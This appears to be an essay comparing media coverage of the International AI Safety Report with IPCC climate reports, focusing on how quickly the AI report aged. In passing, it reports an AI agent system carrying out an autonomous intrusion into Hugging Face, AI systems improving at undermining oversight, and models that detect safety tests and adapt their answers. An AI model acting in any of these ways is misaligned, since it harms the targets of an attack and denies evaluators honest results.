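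The AI report may also have been out of date by the time it was published. Bengio's team stopped writing the January 2025 edition 55 days before publication. Just over two weeks after they stopped, OpenAI announced its o3 model, so Bengio added a note, which Lowey quoted at length. According to the note, early results showed o3 performing much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and beating many human experts on some of them. Bengio wrote that finding out what the trend implied for safety, within weeks or months, was an urgent priority.

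DeepSeek released the model that had shaken the markets even later, more than six weeks after Bengio's team had stopped writing. Reporters who wanted to connect it with the report therefore needed Bengio to explain the connection.

Yet the IPCC takes longer to publish. Its August 2021 report covered only research that journals had accepted by 31 January, more than six months before the release. That delay is more than three times the AI report's, but nobody seems to have thought the findings out of date. Half a year adds little to a record of warming that goes back to the nineteenth century, whereas a new generation of AI models can come out in that time.

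Bengio's team intended the key updates to deal with this problem, and the updates did reach officials. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) went online the day that update came out. The February 2026 edition repeated some findings from the updates, but few newspaper readers would have seen them already, since no newspaper is known to have covered the updates.

Readers were more likely to have already seen the findings elsewhere. For example, when companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, they announced the change themselves. A specialist reporter will already know much of what is in any review of published work, including the IPCC's. But an IPCC summary also records what 195 governments have just agreed to, which nobody can report before the session ends.

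The clearest example of the report becoming outdated came after publication. The February 2026 edition's section on cyberattacks stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" and that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". The trade site TechInformed based its story on those two statements, and Milmo included the same point among the Guardian's seven takeaways.

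In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, quotes the company's statement that the intrusion was "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system". This wording nearly reverses the sentence Bengio's team had published less than six months earlier.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help, in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, so this was easier than attacking a well-guarded company, but in February AI could not reliably do long, multi-stage tasks of this kind. The result made the AI report out of date on this point, and it came from the institute that houses part of the report's secretariat.

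Bengio's team had been right about the evidence available at the time, and the finding was still current in February, so its ageing can't have reduced coverage that month. It does make the report less useful to reporters later. Someone writing about AI and hacking in August 2026 would have needed to check whether the February edition still held before quoting it.

Reporters can quote IPCC findings for years. SR15's estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C was still usable when the next assessment began to appear in 2021. The long interval between assessments also makes each one more of an event than an annual publication like the International AI Safety Report. Climate Foresight's round-up of coverage of the February 2022 IPCC report quotes a Guardian editorial pointing out that the scientists would not report again until the end of the decade, when it would be too late.

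### Storms and break-ins

Extreme weather gives reporters a way to illustrate an IPCC report. In August 2021 newspapers ran more climate coverage than in any month since December 2009, according to MeCCO's *Nothing cool about it* (2021), and most of it was about fires, floods, storms and heat. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* records that many papers printed photographs of burning trees and buildings in Greece beside their articles on the IPCC's findings. Weather stories sometimes cited the report too. When a tropical storm reached Haiti, the *New York Times* cited it on how such storms had grown stronger.

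That second use was less common than one might expect, at least on American television. Media Matters' *TV news shows largely fail to mention IPCC climate report* counted 95 segments on extreme weather between 11 and 18 August 2021, starting two days after the release. Only 12 mentioned the IPCC report. None of the 113 weather reports that the networks' meteorologists gave on the same events mentioned the IPCC or climate change. So the weather probably increased coverage of the IPCC report more at its launch than afterwards.

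In the summer of 2026, AI had its own disasters, or at least alarming near misses, and by September they were major news. CBS News ran a story headlined *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, and AFP interviewed Bengio about the danger of AI agents that can get past companies' defences. The Korea Times published the interview as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The article introduces Bengio as a Montreal professor, Turing Award winner and founder of LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI, but does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

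Bengio did not cite the AI report either when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that independent experts had validated the evidence of dangerous behaviour by AI agents, which would have been a natural place to cite a report by a hundred such experts. He also called for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. The AI report makes no recommendations, so it could have supported his description of the problem but not those demands.

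Reporters looking for an official scientific view could also cite newer sources than the February report. As Xinhua reported, the UN panel had published its preliminary report on 1 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and the panel's September warning was about the incident itself.

These are only two examples, and other stories about the incidents may well cite the AI report. It would be odd if none did, because parts of it had held up well. Storms are usually consistent with what the IPCC has written about them. The break-in contradicted the AI report's section on cyberattacks but fitted its section on AI systems getting better at undermining oversight. A reporter could have cited the report as a warning that came true or as proof of how fast AI was moving, but no known story did either.

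Some of the report's findings also became news again later, credited to other sources. One was the first key update's finding about models that recognise tests. More than a year later, in early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, which collects headlines, listed a story that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. The headline credited the finding to OpenAI.
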